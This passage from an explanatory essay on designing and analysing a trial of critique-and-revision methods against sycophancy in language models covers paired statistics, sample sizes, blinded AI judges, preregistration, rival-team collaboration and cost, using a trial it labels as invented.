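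The margin over equal-compute sampling is only 1 point, which is consistent with the 5 points from the critique. The model makes good use of the critiques' content, but it would do almost as well by writing more answers and choosing one. İşcan found a similar result in code repair, where real test facts beat a placebo and tied with fresh sampling.

### Questions on which two arms disagree

All the arms answer the same questions, so the researchers can compare them question by question. This is called a paired analysis. In the invented trial, the matched critique passes on 612 questions and revision without critique on 567:

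| | Revision without critique passes | Revision without critique fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched critique passes** | 543 | 69 |
| **Matched critique fails** | 24 | 264 |

The two arms get the same result on 807 questions, so those questions don't help decide which arm is better. On the other 93, called discordant pairs, one arm passes and the other fails. If critiques made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, as in the code-repair experiment, and a split as uneven as 69 to 24 would come up less than once in 100,000 trials. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results.

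The discordant pairs also give the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between sets of questions. With *b* and *c* as the two discordant counts and *n* as the number of questions,

*standard error* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(93 − 45²/900) / 900 ≈ 1.06 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 2.9 to 7.1 points. If the two arms had answered separate sets of 900 questions, the standard error would be 2.24 points and the interval would run from 0.6 to 9.4. Each arm would then need about four and a half times as many questions to match the precision of the paired analysis.

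### How many questions

The researchers can choose the number of questions after a small pilot. Suppose 150 questions give a standard error of 2.6 points for a paired difference, and the smallest difference worth detecting is 3 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so

*n* = 150 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 2.6 / 3)² ≈ 880

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so if the true difference is 3 points, four trials in five will find it significant. With only the 150 pilot questions, even the critique's 5 points would narrowly miss significance, with an interval from −0.1 to 10.1.

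The pilot matters because standard errors differ so much between comparisons. Mirzaei's ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points with 150 questions, which would mean the trial needs anywhere from about 220 to 1,340. The sampling arm will probably need more questions than the others, because most of its answers don't start from the shared draft and so its results will differ from theirs more often. In an example with different assumptions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) needed 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

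Drawing several answers to each question also reduces the noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from which questions the researchers happened to choose.

Different wordings of the same question count as one question. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on whether a model accepts being stopped or modified, phrased each in six ways, and treated the 30 questions as the independent units. If researchers turned 150 scenarios into 900 prompts and analysed them as 900 separate questions, the confidence intervals would be too narrow. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the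 questions as independent.

Each comparison in the trial also adds a chance of a false positive. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers should therefore name one main comparison in advance, such as matched critique against revision without critique, and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

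### A difference that is not significant

With 900 questions and a standard error of about 1.06 points, critique's 1-point margin over sampling has a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 3.1. This does not show that critique and sampling are equally good, because critique could be 3 points better or 1 point worse. Detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 8,000 questions.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) handles this well. It tested whether several AI agents work out value-added tax better than one. The single agent, with a tuned prompt and a similar token budget, scored 6.5 points lower than the multi-agent system, a difference of fewer than three cases in a sample of just 40. Under its preregistered rule, the study had to report that the larger budget could still explain the multi-agent system's advantage. It called the result inconclusive,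 "not a null", and noted that the data leaned towards the extra agents.

To show that two arms are practically equal, the researchers could use the rule from the test-generation study by Liang and colleagues, which required the whole interval to lie within 2 points of zero. With as much noise as in the pilot, a trial of two truly equal arms would need about 2,700 questions for an 80% chance of meeting that standard, three times as many as the main comparison.

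Kaplan's study includes two checks that would make a negative result easier to trust. The first compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. In the sycophancy trial, the researchers could run the arm without a critique twice. The second introduces a change of known size. The researchers could take passing answers that make up 5% of one arm, replace them with clearly sycophantic ones, and check that the score falls by about 5 points. If it doesn't, the judge may not be detecting the fault that the critiques are meant to correct.

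### Hiding the arm from the judge

Researchers already use blinded AI judges. Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, compared models that rewrite a whole program file with models that make a series of small edits. GPT-4.1 scored 7,161 finished files, one at a time. For each, it saw the instruction and the original file, but not the model's name, its training method or whether the code had passed an automatic check. Both approaches end with a complete file, so the format did not reveal which one the model had used.

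Blinding the judge can't correct an imbalance elsewhere in a study. Andrejev disclosed that the edit-based models trained on about ten times as many tokens as the others. The whole-file models still did better, so the imbalance is unlikely to explain their lead, but it would have made a win for the edit-based models hard to interpret.

The format is more revealing in *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026), which compared systems that propose research problems. *SGHA* removed the systems' names, put the proposals into a common template and used five judges from different companies. If a system did not produce an item in the template, such as a list of ambiguities, the field read "not provided". The paper's new system was designed to list ambiguities, and it scored 7.61 out of 10 for handling them, against 2.81 for a rival running on the same model. This was its largest lead on any criterion. The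 lists may have been useful, but a judge could have told the two systems apart by the fields marked "not provided".

The sycophancy trial can follow Andrejev's procedure. Each call gives the judge the user's message, the written criterion and one answer, with answers from all arms scored in random order. The same judge later rescores the matched-critique answers in separate calls, this time with a note saying they are revisions. The text is identical both times, so any change in score beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency comes from the note.

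### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that it should become standard in studies of how AI models behave, because researchers can easily keep adjusting an experiment until it gives the result they want. Vaccaro tested whether showing a model an irrelevant number would pull its estimates towards that number. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from a strong effect in that direction to a strong effect in the opposite one, so a researcher could have published almost any conclusion by reporting only some of the combinations.

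Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, including the judge's, and the rules for handling refusals. The refusal rules matter in a trial of harmful answers because a refusal could count as a success, a failure or missing data, and a researcher who decides after seeing the results can pick whichever favors the method. For the sycophancy trial, the plan would also specify the rule for choosing among samples, the procedure for shuffling critiques and the main comparison.

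Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily repeat it until it succeeds. Vaccaro is replying to some economists who call preregistration pointless for such experiments. A more serious problem is that a researcher can run the whole trial in private and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, but a dishonest researcher can lie about that. A stronger protection is to have outsiders write the test questions after the plan is public, so that researchers can't try out their methods on those questions before registering.

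The plan can allow for unplanned findings. İşcan registered such findings from an earlier stage as new hypotheses and tested them on fresh output. The programming problems were the same, however, so this was not a replication on new tasks.

### Teams with opposed commitments

Preregistration doesn't stop a team from preparing one arm better than another. To limit this, each arm should get the same number of attempts at its prompt, the same practice questions and the same hours of work. *Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders*, a protocol for a trial at two centres, takes a similar approach. Each therapy has its own trainers, supervisors and therapists, all equally committed to it, and the two teams get equal support and contribute equal hours.

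Leykin and DeRubeis (2009), in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, distinguished an allegiance association from an allegiance bias. Comparing results from teams with opposite preferences can help to show whether an association reflects bias. If the true efficacy hypothesis is right, the teams should get the same result when they compare the same two treatments. If allegiance biases trials, each team's results will tend to favour the treatment it prefers.

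Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, looked for this pattern in published work. They found 19 pairs of trials that compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but were run by researchers with opposing allegiances. In 10 pairs, at least one team concluded that its own therapy was better and neither concluded that the rival's was, which they regarded as a sign of bias. *Allegiance Association or Bias?* (Zimmerman, 2021), the dissertation behind the study, reports that five of the seven most closely matched pairs showed the pattern. In a minority of the 19 pairs, the results looked more like real differences between the therapies.

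Zimmerman and Marcus conclude that allegiance biases are "ubiquitous", which is too strong for a pattern found in 10 of 19 pairs. If every trial were equally likely to favour one therapy, the other or neither, about a third of the pairs, or six of the 19, would show the pattern by chance. The result is suggestive, but the teams ran separate trials and could also have differed in their patients and therapists.

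In an adversarial collaboration, the opposing teams run one trial together. Leichsenring and colleagues recommend this for therapy research. They also recommend having outsiders review the design before anyone knows the results and keeping the statisticians blind to the conditions. The trial described earlier, in which sites with different allegiances got similar results, was such a collaboration. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues concluded from it that allegiance need not bias a well-controlled trial with properly trained therapists (*Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, 2011).

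For the sycophancy trial, people who believe in critique would write the critic's instructions, and people who doubt it would write the prompts for the single answer and the sampling arm. Both teams would approve the sham critiques, since believers might make them too distracting and sceptics too helpful. They would also agree in advance on what result would count against each side. A third group would run the trial and label the arms with coded names until the analysis was finished.

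The teams could then exchange their methods exactly, which therapists cannot do. *Intellectual conflicts of interest*, from The Embassy of Good Science, points out that a therapy inventor's good results may depend on skills that nobody else has. Most of the equivalent skill in a critique method is in the prompts, which anyone can copy. Suppose each team writes its own prompts for every arm, and critique gains 5 points with the believers' prompts and 1 point with the sceptics'. The believers may have written a better critic or a worse baseline. Running the believers' critic against the sceptics' baseline, and the other way round, would show which.

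An outside group should still repeat the trial with new questions and other models, because two rival teams may share an assumption that neither questions, such as what counts as sycophancy.

### Whether only the total matters

A user who gets a better answer has no reason to care whether the critique or the second pass improved it. In the invented trial, the procedure raises the number of good answers from 60 to 68 out of 100, and the 3 gained from the second pass are as useful to that user as the 5 gained from the critique. On this view, the sham arms interest only theorists.

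The objection is right about the sham arms if the only choice is between this procedure and a single answer. But even then the researchers need a blinded judge, because users get nothing from the 3 points that the label added. They also need the sampling arm, because the total benefit of a method depends on what else users could have bought, and the same money could have bought them 67 good answers.

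*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports accuracy and cost per attempt for three review setups, which is enough for a buyer to choose among them. With one critic reviewing the agent's work once, accuracy was 62.7% at $0.47 per attempt, including the agent's own work, the critic's checks and any revisions. A second round of review raised accuracy to 65.6% and the cost to $0.61. Using two critics in a single round gave 64.4% for $0.60, so the second round looks better value than the second critic. But these figures don't show whether the second round helped because of what the critic said or because the agent spent longer on the task, and a longer run without a critic might be cheaper.

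The separate parts matter more to developers, who keep changing their systems. If most of a gain comes from the second pass, a better critic will add little, and the gain may disappear with a new model that already checks its own work. If the gain comes from the critiques, improving the critic is worthwhile. A developer who relies on written principles to make a model safe also needs to know whether the principles have any effect, because if they don't, rewriting them will achieve nothing.

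### What the trial would cost

In one round, each question takes nine calls to produce the answers: one for the draft, three for the revisions without a matched critique, two for the matched critique and its revision, and three to write two more answers and choose among the samples. The shuffled critiques need no extra calls because they can come from other questions. The judge makes seven more calls, one for each arm and one with the label. That is 16 calls per question, or 14,400 for 900 questions. Comparing only the draft with the final revision would take five calls per question, or 4,500 in all. At an assumed price of one cent per call, the full trial costs $144 and the simple one $45.

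People's time is likely to cost more. Someone has to write 900 questions that aren't variations on one another, with a criterion for each. If two people check the judge by marking 300 answers each, at two minutes an answer, that takes 20 hours in total. Equal tuning also means paying for careful work on baselines the researchers may hope to beat. Repeating the trial on three models triples the number of calls, but the questions and criteria can be reused.

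Long tasks would make the trial more expensive. At about 60 cents per attempt, the price of the reviewed agents above, six arms of 900 tasks would cost roughly $3,200 before any judging, and some agents cost far more. To save money, a small laboratory could drop the generic and shuffled critiques and make no claim about why the method works. It could instead run fewer tasks in every arm, but with 150 tasks and the pilot's level of noise, the trial would usually miss a true difference of 5 points.
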